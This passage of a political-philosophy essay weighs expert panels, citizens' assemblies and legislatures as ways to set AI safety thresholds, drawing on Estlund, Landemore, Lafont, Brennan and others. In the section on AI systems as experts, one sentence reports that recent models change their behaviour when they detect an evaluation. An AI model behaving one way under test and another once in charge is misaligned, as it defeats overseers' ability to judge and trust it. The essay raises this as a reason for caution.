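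The driving example needs hardly any expertise, though. Anyone whom drivers would follow could tell them to keep left, and a legislature or a citizens' assembly could announce an N of 3 just as well. Another of Peter's examples, adapted from Estlund, better supports giving experts authority. During an emergency on a plane, a flight attendant tells the passengers how to get out. They need both a single set of instructions and an attendant who knows what he is doing. Peter denies that he would have any real authority if he panicked and yelled random instructions that happened to work. A threshold for network attacks is closer to the evacuation than to the driving example, because some numbers would be badly wrong.

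### Choosing whom to obey

Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that expertise almost never gives a person authority in politics, though it sometimes can elsewhere, as when a doctor on a flight tells another passenger how to resuscitate someone. On the service view, the expert's authority compensates for a weakness in the person who obeys, but it can do this only if that person can work out whom to obey without running into the same weakness. For example, someone who can't judge medical treatments may be just as bad at judging who is a competent doctor.

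If a company whose judgment is biased towards profit picks its own experts, it will tend to choose lenient ones, and it may sincerely believe that they are the best. The White House Accord is open to the same objection, since each company hires its own outside evaluator.

Viehoff says that the person who obeys must be better at identifying the authority than at judging the original question, and usually quite a bit better. On the invented figures, this seems too strong. The company decides correctly 70 per cent of the time on its own, and the right panel does so 90 per cent of the time. If a wrong panel were always wrong, obeying would improve the company's decisions only if it picked the right panel more than 78 per cent of the time (0.7/0.9). But a wrong panel might be right half the time, and then obeying would help as long as the company picked the right panel more than half the time.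 Viehoff is still right that a company can be so bad at choosing that obedience makes its decisions worse.

The problem is harder for moral questions. The doctor's orders bind the passenger only because the passenger already has a duty to help. Political authorities usually claim more, because they tell people what to do all things considered, and that takes moral expertise. A customer can recognise a good shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because he can feel whether they fit. People have no separate test for a good moral judge and can only compare her judgments with their own considered views. Those with different moral outlooks will therefore pick different experts, and no expert will have authority over most of the community.

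Citizens might instead all obey someone for a reason unrelated to expertise, as a child obeys a parent. A country could habitually follow whoever held the title of chief AI scientist, which would work as long as the title went to real experts. But the title would bring money and status, so people without the expertise would seek it, and citizens who obeyed out of habit would have no way to notice when it stopped going to experts.

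Viehoff's argument concerns authority over a whole political community, and it has less force against a panel that regulates only frontier AI. The panel's rules bind a handful of companies, all of which employ people who can read its methods and repeat its tests. These companies could agree on a panel much more easily than millions of citizens could. Even so, a panel on catastrophic risk may have little track record, because the events it tries to prevent are rare and nobody can count the ones it stopped. The companies' technical staff also have no special ability to recognise who best judges how much danger a hospital should accept.

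### Institutions with bounded power

Experts might do better to claim authority only over subjects in which other people can recognise them as experts. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey defends a system of this kind, "limited epistocracy", in which specialised institutions rule, each only within its own field, such as public health or climate science. Each institution holds the best available knowledge in its field, which non-experts could not work out for themselves even with time and access to the research. People have good reason to believe what it tells them. Its directives bind citizens on pain of punishment, without first needing an elected official's approval.

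Jeffrey thinks this avoids the dispute over who counts as politically wise, because scientific fields already have their own standards for deciding who is an expert, and most outsiders accept them. An institution can also combine more information than any one member could, and it has procedures in place before an emergency starts. Her most persuasive example is Hurricane Katrina, where critics blamed the slow response partly on the inexperience of President Bush's appointee as director of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and partly on a governor and a mayor who delayed declaring an emergency. Jeffrey imagines merging FEMA with the National Weather Service so that a finding by the forecasters would automatically activate its emergency powers. In the AI case, the panel's finding that a model had succeeded four times would halt deployment at once, without a minister's signature.

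Jeffrey defines limited epistocracy strictly. If an agency's right to rule comes from the elected officials who set it up, she counts the arrangement as democratic. In a true limited epistocracy, the institution's directives would bind people even if those officials refused to approve them. She struggles to find a convincing example. Her main one is the World Trade Organization, which she thinks has the final say on some trade disputes because it is the expert body. But governments created it by treaty and agreed to accept its rulings, which explains its authority at least as well. Jeffrey replies that if no such institutions exist yet, we may need some.

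She also argues that limited epistocracy meets Estlund's acceptability test, because the experts interfere with people only for good reasons and someone who dismisses climate science as bogus does not have a qualified viewpoint. This doesn't answer Estlund, whose test also covers the choice of who holds power. It also doesn't address the hospital nurse, who accepts the measurements but disputes the level of risk.

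Jeffrey partly agrees with the nurse. She grants that climate scientists have no standing to tell anyone to put the climate ahead of poverty, and that people who reject the values behind a directive often won't comply with it. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, some Liberians kept to traditional healing and burial customs despite government measures, and researchers later identified this as a major obstacle to stopping the virus. Jeffrey therefore requires every directive to offer options, so that people with different values can comply without giving up a reasonable fundamental commitment. "Evacuate or pay a fine" would not meet this requirement if a religious minority could neither leave nor afford the fine.

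An AI panel could do something similar by letting a developer choose between halting the model and releasing it only to vetted customers under close monitoring. That respects the developer's values but gives the nurse no choice, because her hospital bears the risk whichever option the developer takes. Jeffrey sees that one citizen's poor choice can hurt others, and she wants the options to preserve good outcomes. But somebody has to decide which options are safe enough, and if the panel does, it is again choosing how much risk other people must bear.

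She also takes seriously the worry that experts share hidden biases. By her figures, white men made up 51 per cent of the American science and engineering workforce in 2013. Part of her answer is that an institution with a narrow remit can do only limited damage. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, where one threshold could decide whether an entire economy gets to use a new model.

### A right to competent decisions

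In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent power. He imagines three juries. One convicts after ignoring the evidence, another because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third because the defendant is Muslim. None has any authority over the defendant, and the state would act unjustly if it knowingly enforced the verdict. From this Brennan draws his competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously alter their prospects, by force when the decision to do so was made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way.

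The principle applies even when the verdict is right. Brennan compares the bad jury to a physician who asks a witch doctor to pick a drug by reading letters in alphabet soup. The physician wrongs the patient by exposing him to needless risk, even if the letters spell the right drug. A legislature that set N at 3 because 3 sounded moderate would wrong the public and any company that had to halt in much the same way.

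Brennan aims the argument mainly at voters, and would limit the vote to people who can show competence, perhaps by passing an exam. He thinks this avoids Estlund's expert/boss fallacy because he argues only that the incompetent should not have power over others, not that the competent are entitled to rule.

But someone still has to draw the line between them, and Brennan, who accepts the acceptability test, admits that this seems to break it. A reasonable person could object that an exam weighs economics too heavily, or that it fails a woman who knows little about the candidates but sensibly follows her well-informed sister. Brennan responds that restricting the vote is less unjust in itself than letting incompetent people rule, and that it would probably produce better results, although he says we don't know this for sure. In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015),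 Mulligan goes further and argues that objections like Estlund's would also be fatal to democracy and every other plausible system. If so, a comparison like Brennan's may be the best anyone can offer.

The argument supports expert bodies less than it first seems to. Brennan does not object to a jury of lay people that attends to the evidence and reasons about it fairly, so a citizens' assembly that did the same could meet his standard. Experts could also fall short of it. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that political competence includes moral knowledge about which policies are permissible, and that the people who have it are hard to identify. An engineer might pass any exam on network security without having thought seriously about how much danger the public should accept.

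Brennan's principle also applies to each decision separately. A jury's good decisions in other cases don't help a defendant whose case it decided carelessly. An expert panel would likewise need to show that it had handled each threshold properly, rather than rely on its general reputation.

### Disputed experts and distrusted experts

Peter thinks that expertise can be enough for authority when it is really available and the order triggers a reason to comply, but that it soon falls short in politics. Questions about abortion, climate change or social services involve facts that are hard to establish and values that are hard to settle, and people often contest the experts' claims for good reasons. The experts then lose their claim to authority, which has to come from another source. Citizens can agree to accept the decisions of political institutions, just as two people in a dispute can agree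 to accept an arbitrator's decision without knowing which of them is right.

Peter's view still gives expert bodies important support. She holds that a government's orders lose their authority if it ignores reliable knowledge. A legislature or citizens' assembly that set N without looking at the test results would therefore have a weak claim to authority, however fair its procedure.

Peter does not provide a way to tell when a challenge is valid. A company that disliked an N of 3 could pay for a report recommending 6. If every such challenge blocked the panel's authority, regulated companies could free themselves from it whenever they liked. Somebody has to distinguish serious scientific disagreement from disagreement that a company has paid for, and other experts are often best able to do it.

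A separate dispute concerns whether people can be experts if the public doesn't regard them as experts. It began in September 2021, when the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15. The committee thought the medical benefit was too small, given the uncertainty about heart inflammation. American officials recommended the vaccines for the same age group. A few days after the committee's decision, the British government offered them anyway, partly because of the disruption to schools.

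Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, argue that on matters affecting the public, being an expert partly consists in being trusted as one, so experts should admit uncertainty and be open about the values behind their advice. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that expertise does not depend on being trusted. He cites Cassandra, who was right about Troy although nobody believed her, and the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation that Shell planned to sink in 1995. Shell broke it up on land after environmental groups objected, but a later analysis that all sides accepted found that sinking it would have done less environmental harm. Watson also does not expect openness to win much trust. British consumers estimated the safety of a genetically modified food fairly sensibly, but their confidence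 fell sharply when they heard that the government considered it safe.

Watson is more convincing about knowledge, since a virus behaves the same way whether or not people believe the virologists. But both sides are discussing whom to believe, and Giubilini and colleagues say they don't mean political authority. Viehoff connects expertise to political authority. On his account, an expert's authority depends on whether people *can* reliably identify her, and she keeps it if they could but don't bother. A company that could easily check the panel's work but refuses to is therefore still bound by the panel's decision. Viehoff adds that determined people can destroy the conditions that let others recognise experts, and suspects that climate change denial has worked this way. An AI company could do the same by filling the debate with unreliable benchmarks. Making experts recognisable therefore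 takes work, and Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, shifts attention from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions.

A regulator can't follow Watson's advice that everyone suspend judgment when experts disagree, because the model either goes on sale or stays off the market while the experts argue. Somebody therefore has to decide, before the argument starts, who bears the burden of proof.

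*Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice* (2025) argues that the real problem in the vaccine case was persistent ambiguity about which benefits should count, and for whom, so the disagreement may not have been mainly scientific. If one AI expert counts only deaths and another also counts lost wages, more data will not bring their values of N together.

### AI systems as the experts

The service argument does not require the expert to be human. If an AI system judged safety questions better than any human panel, Raz's reasoning would seem to favour obeying it, and a system built by the AI industry could end up writing the rules for that industry.

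Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, alone or together. Some of those objections might be weaker because, for instance, an AI has no social class whose interests it could favour, although the company that trained it might have passed on its own biases.

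Donahue has a different objection to AI rule, and thinks the objection also defeats every other form of epistocracy. Under such systems a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, lacks adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. If a country abolishes a cruel practice after decades of argument and campaigning, its people have achieved something together. They would have much less to be proud of if a machine had ordered the change.

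The objection seems strongest for decisions that are mostly about values, such as how much danger to accept in exchange for new medicines. It is much weaker for measurement. Few people would think their country had lost a chance at moral greatness because software had scored ten simulated attacks. If an AI regulator would prevent a catastrophe that a human one would miss, it is also unclear how much collective achievement should count against the lives saved. A defender of human experts could also say that building a good regulator and keeping it honest is itself a collective achievement.

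For now, it would also be hard in practice to establish that the AI was the better judge, which people would need to do before they had reason to obey it. Rost observes that recent models change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, so a model could judge well during a trial period and differently once it was in charge.

### The authority that survives

In a footnote, Viehoff describes a kind of expert authority that his argument does not rule out. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to minimise the risk of spreading infectious diseases, and the best way to do this is to obey the government's chief scientist, then the scientist may have authority over them. Viehoff does not consider this a core case of political authority, because someone other than the scientist has already set the goal.

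An AI panel could have authority on the same terms. A legislature, or another body whose authority does not rest on expertise, would first impose a duty on developers and decide how much risk is acceptable. The panel would then determine what a developer must do to comply. Suppose a model passes a test if it breaks into a simulated network no more than N times in ten attempts. Lawmakers decide that a model which breaks in half the time should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, a limit the panel could not have worked out from its knowledge of networks. If the attempts are independent, such a model would pass about 1 per cent of the time with N at 1 and 5.5 per cent with N at 2, so N can be no higher than 1. A company that thinks 2 is close enough should accept the panel's answer.

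The company should not choose the panel's members, since its interest in a quick release would distort the choice. Viehoff distinguishes a duty to obey experts because they are experts from a reason to appoint experts to offices that already have authority. If the office has authority on other grounds, the people under it benefit from a reliable office-holder even if they can't tell that she is reliable. Only the people who appoint her need to be able to judge that. Those people can also misjudge her, and Viehoff warns against fixing the qualifications for decades, because the skills that matter may change. In a field that moves as fast as AI, appointments and eligibility rules should probably expire after a few years. Viehoff also denies that experts have any right to such offices, and any recognition they deserve could take the form of a prize.

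The panel's orders should also do something that advice could not, such as holding rival companies to the same numerical limit. Outsiders need to be able to repeat the panel's tests and read its reasons for each decision. When serious experts contest the panel's answer, it loses its claim to authority on that point, and the decision returns to the body that created the panel.

Even then, the panel's superior knowledge cannot justify fining a company that ignores the panel, because coercion has to pass Estlund's acceptability test. This arrangement could include Jeffrey's automatic trigger if the legislature had already made it law that the panel's finding halts a model immediately. But it would be incompatible with her stronger claim that the finding would bind the developer even if no legislature had ever agreed to it.

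## The case for assemblies of randomly selected citizens

Before experts can calculate how strict a safety test must be, somebody has to decide how often a dangerous model may pass it. Supporters of sortition want ordinary citizens, chosen by lottery, to make that decision. DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that AI raises political and social questions as well as technical ones, and that companies, experts or politicians alone cannot answer them.

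### From the invitation to the vote

Organisers start by picking people at random from a list of residents, addresses or telephone numbers and asking whether they would serve. Taiwan did this in 2024, when fraudsters were posting large numbers of AI-generated advertisements online. Audrey Tang, the country's first minister of digital affairs, recalls that the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what the country should do.

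Most people ignore such invitations, so the organisers hold a second draw among those who volunteer, weighted so that the final group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. If women are half the population but only 30 of every 100 volunteers, each woman who volunteers gets a better chance of a seat than each man. The Taiwanese organisers ended up with 447 people.

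The members then receive a briefing, usually with written material, talks by experts and time to question them. For an AI safety threshold, they would need to learn what the test measures, how past models have scored and what damage a successful attack can do. Next, they deliberate in small groups. In Taiwan they met online in 44 groups of about ten. Tang says AI software ran each session by displaying transcripts, summarising the discussion, prompting quiet people to speak and limiting interruptions to five seconds.

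Assemblies vote at the end, some by simple majority and others by a larger share. Taiwan's tables worked by consent, so an idea went forward only if everyone at the table could live with it, and the most drastic proposals did not advance. The voting rule would matter for a safety threshold. Suppose nine people at a table want to halt a model if more than one attack in ten succeeds, and the tenth person cannot accept a limit below five in ten. A majority vote would set the limit at one in ten, while the consent rule might produce a limit of five in ten or no limit at all.

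### Why a lottery suits the acceptability test

Estlund's case against expert rule applies when someone claims that one group is wiser than the rest. Choosing citizens by lottery requires no such claim. A nurse, a shopkeeper and a network engineer are equally likely to be invited, and a citizen who asks why others were chosen instead of her can truthfully be told that the draw could just as well have picked her.

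An assembly can learn and argue, as a jury does, so it may do much better than chance.

After weeks of briefing, assembly members will know more about AI safety than most people outside the room. If the organisers then said that everyone must obey the members because they know better, they would be committing the expert/boss fallacy with a new set of experts. Supporters would be safer defending the procedure, on the grounds that groups selected and briefed this way tend to decide well, whoever is in them. Estlund would still ask whether everyone with a qualified viewpoint can see that this is true.

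### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known theoretical argument that such groups decide well comes from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a group's skill at solving problems depends at least as much on how differently its members think as on their individual ability. More people bring more ways of looking at a problem, and when a whole country cannot deliberate together, selecting members by lottery preserves much of that variety.

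She draws on a theorem from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. In an invented example of how it works, there are four ways to set up a hacking test, A to D, which score 0, 4, 6 and 10 for how well they predict real attacks. Asha and Ben each start from one of the four and improve it until they get stuck. When they work together, each takes over where the other gets stuck.

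| Starting setup | Asha ends at | Ben ends at | Together they end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 0) | D | B | D |
| B (score 4) | D | B | D |
| C (score 6) | C | D | D |
| D (score 10) | D | D | D |
| Average final score | 9 | 7 | 10 |

Asha is more able than Ben. But a team of two people who think like Asha still averages 9, because both get stuck at C, while Asha and Ben together always reach 10.

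Hong and Page imagine drawing a large crowd from a pool of such problem solvers. They compare a team of the crowd's best performers with a team of the same size picked at random, and prove that the random team does better if the numbers are large enough and certain conditions hold. The proof assumes that nobody in the pool can reach the best answer from every starting point, but that for any other answer, somebody in the pool can find a better one. It also assumes that one type of problem solver is the best on average and that everybody agrees which answers are better.

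The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has almost no content. The pool contains a limited number of types, so if it is large enough, copies of the best type take all the top places. The "able" team therefore consists entirely of copies of Asha. The random team is large enough to include every type, including Asha's, and the theorem's conditions already guarantee that a team with every type never gets stuck. Thompson is right. The theorem shows that many copies of one mind share the same blind spot, which is not very surprising.

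Hong and Page also ran computer simulations in which the best performers were not identical, and the random teams still did slightly better. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues extended the simulations in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) and found that the result holds for problems where similar answers can have very different scores. When similar answers tend to score similarly, a method that worked before will probably work again, and teams of the best performers can do better.

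None of this shows that a citizens' assembly would do better than a panel of AI experts. Two experts with different blind spots would also score 10 in the invented case. A hundred citizens asked to configure a simulated network might include nobody who could improve on a bad setup, which would violate one of the theorem's conditions. Another condition, that everybody agrees which answers are better, fails when the question is how much danger to accept. That is the question for which supporters most want an assembly, and for which the case for one is otherwise strongest.

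The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) raises a related doubt about defending assemblies by their good results. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory*, she points out that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a group that mirrors the population always made better decisions than any other group. An organiser who cared only about results might add some foreigners for variety, or leave out citizens who are likely to be biased, as courts do when they select juries.

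A more modest version of Landemore's broader point holds. The nurse may know that her hospital has only one person looking after its network at weekends, which no benchmark records. A body without people like her would miss such facts, but she could supply them as a witness. The reason to give her a vote is that the rule will expose her to danger, and she has as much claim as anyone else to say how much danger is acceptable.

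### What the AI proposals would bind

Writers have proposed several lottery-based bodies for AI, but none of the proposals would let randomly chosen citizens impose a safety threshold backed by legal penalties.

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) responded to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's call for a federal agency to regulate AI. They proposed a global assembly to agree on the limits of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development, and local assemblies to work out specific policies for their own political systems. The United Nations would commission the process. Groups of stakeholders, including leaders in AI, and former members of citizens' assemblies from rich and poor countries would design and run it. They don't say whether governments or companies would have to obey either kind of assembly.

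Landemore was more explicit in August 2026. In Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes a global consultation in three tiers:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution, and show where regions disagree.
2. People deliberate with one another online in real time, with AI facilitators. They test the draft and replace parts of it.
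3. Countries hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. The results go to a global citizens' assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Landemore compares the force of the final document to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The document would not be binding like a treaty, and no court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and a state that ignored it would damage its reputation. She also expects states that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and to favourable supplies of chips. She admits that many signatories of the Universal Declaration violate it every day.

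Only the third tier clearly relies on a lottery. The first includes anyone who uses the chatbots, and Landemore accepts that a draft from a possibly unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion rather than voiding the constitutions. This is a weak defence, since few people would now accept such an exclusion on a promise to fix it later. Her treatment of the first tier as provisional is more convincing. She also reports that *The Economist* compared 25 leading AI models with surveys of 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent. A model that summarised the world's answers could therefore skew them towards its own values, and the model would belong to a company with a stake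 in the outcome.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a body with more immediate force in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). His "People's AI Constitution Council" would consist of 100 randomly selected Americans who serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions, which are documents setting out the values and rules that a company trains its model to follow. The Council would select from submitted drafts rather than write its own. Drafts could come from AI companies, research organisations, and any members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures.

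A company that wanted to sell AI to the federal government would have to train the model it sold on one of the three constitutions. Frazier says no company would be legally required to adopt any of them, because it could give up federal contracts instead. He expects few companies to give up those contracts, and thinks private customers would also come to prefer the approved models. But companies could still sell other customers models trained on different documents. In addition, a constitution might forbid a model to attack a hospital's network but leave open whether a model capable of such an attack may be sold.

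In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Tang for the legal publication Lawfare on October 7. According to Lawfare's summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No*, Tang wants every assembly to name in advance who must act on its recommendations. Tang also wants AI companies to pay for communities to evaluate their models, and to publish how they handle public input. Software could do the clerical work, but people should recruit the members, make the decisions and respond to them. Tang would have assemblies decide which outcomes a community wants and who must answer when a system fails, because those questions change much more slowly than models do. A named official who had to act would find an assembly harder to ignore, but under this plan the assembly would still only make recommendations.

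The proposal closest in subject to a safety threshold is a brief one by Antoine Vergne. Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests several citizen juries working in parallel on advanced AI, one of them on safety review, with a further jury to resolve conflicts between them. It does not specify what legal force their decisions would have. (Landemore and Tang's later essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), turns to the speed of development.)

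### Deference by everyone outside the room

Lafont thinks it would be a mistake to give such assemblies binding power. She starts from a principle close to the acceptability test, that citizens must justify the laws they impose on one another with reasons everyone can reasonably accept. An assembly may meet this standard among its own members, who hear the evidence and persuade each other, but everyone else has to comply without having heard any of it. Lafont calls this blind deference, and describes rule by such an assembly as a more egalitarian version of blind deference to experts.

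She argues that the two attractions of an assembly, which she calls the filter and the mirror, cannot together justify binding power. Deliberation filters out ignorant or careless opinions, and the lottery makes the group a mirror of the population. If the members think much as they did before the briefing, the filter has had no effect. If the briefing has changed their minds, they no longer mirror the public, which has not changed its mind. Suppose 60 per cent of the public and 60 of 100 members want N to be 0 before the briefing, and afterwards 70 of the members favour 3. The assembly can say that the public would choose 3 if it knew more, but most of the public still wants 0, and nobody has given those people a reason to think differently.

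Lafont thinks that sending the decision to a referendum would not solve the problem. Most voters would not have followed the deliberation, so their uninformed opinions would decide the matter and the benefit of the assembly would disappear.

Supporters of sortition have replied that the deference need not be blind. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the pro-lottery blog Equality by Lot, suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public can examine a bill when it reaches the elected house. An assembly can also broadcast its hearings and publish its reasons. Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* partly answers this by separating political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. Broadcasts and published reasons give outsiders information and something to think about, but no control over the decision. The elected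 chamber gives them some control, but it means the assembly can no longer decide alone.

Another reply is that people constantly defer in an elected system too. Hardly anyone reads the evidence behind a rule on aircraft brakes, for example. This is fair, but a voter who dislikes the rule can help remove the politicians responsible for it.

Estlund's version of the test is also easier to meet than Lafont's, because a citizen can accept a procedure while rejecting a particular result. A woman who wants N at 0 need not be persuaded that 3 is better, but she does need a justification for a procedure in which she has no say unless her name is drawn. An equal chance of being invited may not be enough, because it gives her very little power. If 100 people out of an adult population of 250 million serve every two years, her chance of serving at any time in a 60-year adult life is about 1 in 83,000.

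In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont accepts assemblies but wants them to address the public more than politicians, in order to inform public debate. An assembly on AI could publish the number it favours and the arguments that persuaded its members, then leave the public to debate them.

### Who accepts the invitation

The lottery selects people to invite without bias, but those people then decide whether to come. Suppose organisers invite 20,000 people, one in five of whom is very worried about AI. If 12 per cent of the very worried people accept and 2 per cent of the rest do, 800 people (4 per cent) will accept, and 480 of them will be very worried.

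| Group | Invited | Acceptance rate | Volunteers | Share of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried about AI | 4,000 | 12% | 480 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 16,000 | 2% | 320 | 40% |
| Total | 20,000 | 4% | 800 | 100% |

The organisers now draw 100 members who perfectly match the population by age, sex and region. If worry is unrelated to those traits, about 60 of the 100 will be very worried, compared with a fifth of the country. AI enthusiasts could gain a majority in the same way.

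Organisers can ask volunteers how worried they are and give worried people only 20 seats. This corrects for worry, but volunteers may also differ from the population in ways the organisers did not think of, such as their trust in government or how many free weekends they have. The 2 per cent of unworried people who accept may also differ from other unworried people, for instance because they work in the industry.

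This resembles Estlund's worry that educated voters might have a damaging bias nobody has detected. It is less serious for an assembly in one respect, because organisers can shrink the bias by getting more people to accept. They can offer pay, childcare and a right to time off, or make service compulsory, as many countries do for juries. If 90 per cent of the 20,000 were willing to serve, worried people would make up only 22 per cent of the pool, even if all of them were willing. An expert panel has no similar remedy, because its members must be selected for their expertise.

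### Who briefs the members

Members who know little about AI depend on whoever teaches them, and a briefing can mislead even if every statement in it is true. For example, one expert might report that a model broke into a network in two of ten attempts with its safety filters on, while another reports that it succeeded in seven of ten with them off. Members who heard only the first report would probably choose a laxer rule than members who heard only the second.

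Frazier's council is vulnerable to this problem. Experts from government and industry would compile its training materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would probably have a central role in vetting them. Some of the companies whose experts wrote the materials could also submit constitutions to the members trained on them. The Center would also analyse the submissions for the council. Frazier says the Center would not select constitutions, but its warning that a draft poses undue risks might be enough to make the council reject it.

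The usual remedy comes from courtrooms, where each side calls its own witnesses and questions the other's. Hospitals, AI companies and civil liberties groups could each choose some of the experts, and assembly members could demand others. Organisers could also run two assemblies with separately chosen briefing teams. If one settled on 3 and the other on 7, the briefings might be heavily influencing the decisions, although two small groups could also differ by chance. Repeating the experiment several times would help to distinguish these explanations, but it would be expensive.

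Somebody still has to choose the people who select the experts an assembly hears from. This is less objectionable than putting experts in charge, because assembly members can disbelieve what the experts tell them. But supporters need evidence of how often members actually do so, since being free to disbelieve experts doesn't mean that they will.

### Members whom nobody can vote out

If an assembly sets the threshold N at 8 and criminals then use an approved model to shut down hospitals, voters can't punish the assembly's members at the next election, as they could an elected politician, because the assembly will already have disbanded.

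Supporters argue that because randomly selected members will never stand for election, they don't need donations from AI companies and can accept an unpopular limit if the evidence favours it. Members will also live under the rules they set, as ordinary citizens. But a company could still offer a member a job afterwards, and a member with no future in politics may have less reason to work hard at a dull subject.

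People chosen by lot can still be held accountable to some degree. Ancient Athens chose most of its magistrates by lot, examined their conduct when they left office and could remove them before then. A modern law could require assembly members to disclose their interests and explain their decision in public, and could punish bribery. These measures would deter corruption but do little about honest mistakes, which can only be corrected if somebody has the power to change the rule. Under Frazier's plan, each new council can amend or replace its predecessor's choices, and the Center can recall the current council if a constitution no longer suits newer models, but the public can do neither. Letting a legislature repeal an assembly's rule would give the public back some control, but legislators could also use that power to protect an industry that funds their campaigns.

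### Whether the test requires a lottery

The acceptability test does not require random selection, because an election in which everyone has one vote also avoids ranking citizens by wisdom. Estlund would choose whichever acceptable procedure makes better decisions, so supporters of assemblies have to show that they decide at least as well as the alternatives. The Hong–Page theorem cannot establish this, so supporters would need evidence from the record of real assemblies.

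The test permits sortition, but a fair draw alone does not give an assembly authority. If a charity selected 100 citizens flawlessly and briefed them well, and they voted for an N of 3, no company would have a duty to obey. Estlund argues that people would be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent jury system. That argument is harder to make for an AI assembly, because people already have an elected legislature that could decide the same question. It becomes much stronger if that legislature, or the voters in a referendum, created the assembly by law and gave it a limited task.

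The law would also have to make service easy enough that most people accept, let opposing sides choose the briefing experts, and allow someone answerable to voters to reopen the decision. If these conditions were met, a citizen outside the assembly could dislike the number it chose but would have no good objection to its authority to choose. The conditions are easier to meet for a single question, such as how often a dangerous model may pass the test, than for a standing body with power over everything AI companies do.

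## The case for elected legislatures that delegate to expert agencies

A citizens' assembly or expert panel has a much better claim to obedience if an elected legislature has created it by law. Defenders of ordinary representative government wonder what either body then adds. Voters already choose a legislature, which can decide by statute which harms matter and how much danger is tolerable, and can set up an agency to write the technical rules. Courts can strike down rules that exceed the statute, and voters can replace the politicians who passed it. Many countries regulate medicines and aircraft in roughly this way.

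In the hypothetical hacking test, parliament would name attacks on hospitals as the harm to prevent and decide how often a dangerous model may pass. The agency would build the simulated network and calculate N. A company that thought the agency had exceeded its powers could sue, and a nurse who thought the limit was too lax could vote against the party that chose it.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

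The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends this kind of division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Most people have jobs and families and can't master every field of policy. But they can choose the aims of their society, including how much of one aim to give up for another, and leave legislators, officials and experts to find the means. Similarly, a patient can decide that she would rather keep full use of her hand than be free of pain, without knowing which operation would achieve that.

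Christiano argues on grounds of equality that citizens should choose society's aims. Whoever chooses the aims decides how much each person's interests count, so everyone should have an equal say. Experts who faithfully pursue those aims have more influence over how to achieve them, but no greater say in what they are.

*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* quotes a similar distinction from the political theorist Alfred Moore, who says a general knows how to go to war but not whether to. An AI engineer may likewise know how to find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but that doesn't tell her whether the country should accept the danger for the model's benefits.

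But citizens who don't understand the means can't easily tell whether the experts are pursuing the public's aims or their own. Christiano's later essay, *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), relies on people with overlapping knowledge to check the experts. Few voters can understand a report on a network test, but rival engineers can, some legislative staff can follow the engineers, and journalists can follow the staff. If the agency cheated, one of them would probably notice. This is plausible when test results are published, but much less so when only the company and the agency see them.

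The scheme also requires people to tell aims from means, which is often hard in a safety rule.

### One body or the whole system

Whether this division of labour satisfies Estlund's acceptability test depends on whether the test applies to each body that makes rules or only to the political system that body belongs to.

Suppose each body has to pass. An agency's fine costs a company the same whoever wrote the statute, so it seems fair to ask the agency for its own justification. The agency couldn't appeal to the claim that its staff judge risk better, because the nurse could reject that claim. It would have to rely only on measurements that outsiders can repeat, give ordinary citizens votes on N, or send every proposed N to the legislature for approval.

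The agency might reply that its staff claim no special wisdom and, like judges, hold office only because parliament put them there. But the nurse can ask why parliament appointed engineers and no nurses. The answer is that engineers know more, so the appointment itself rests on the invidious comparison. That does little harm if parliament wanted the engineers for their skill at running tests, but it matters a great deal if parliament also left them to decide how many break-ins a hospital should risk.

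Now suppose that only the system as a whole has to pass. Rawls held something like this. He thought citizens exercise political power properly when they do so under a constitution whose essentials everyone could reasonably be expected to endorse. Likewise, in the jury example, nobody owes a defendant a separate justification for each of the twelve jurors. On this reading, an agency made up entirely of experts may set N even though the nurse has no vote in it, as long as she has no qualified objection to the whole arrangement of elections, statute, agency and courts.

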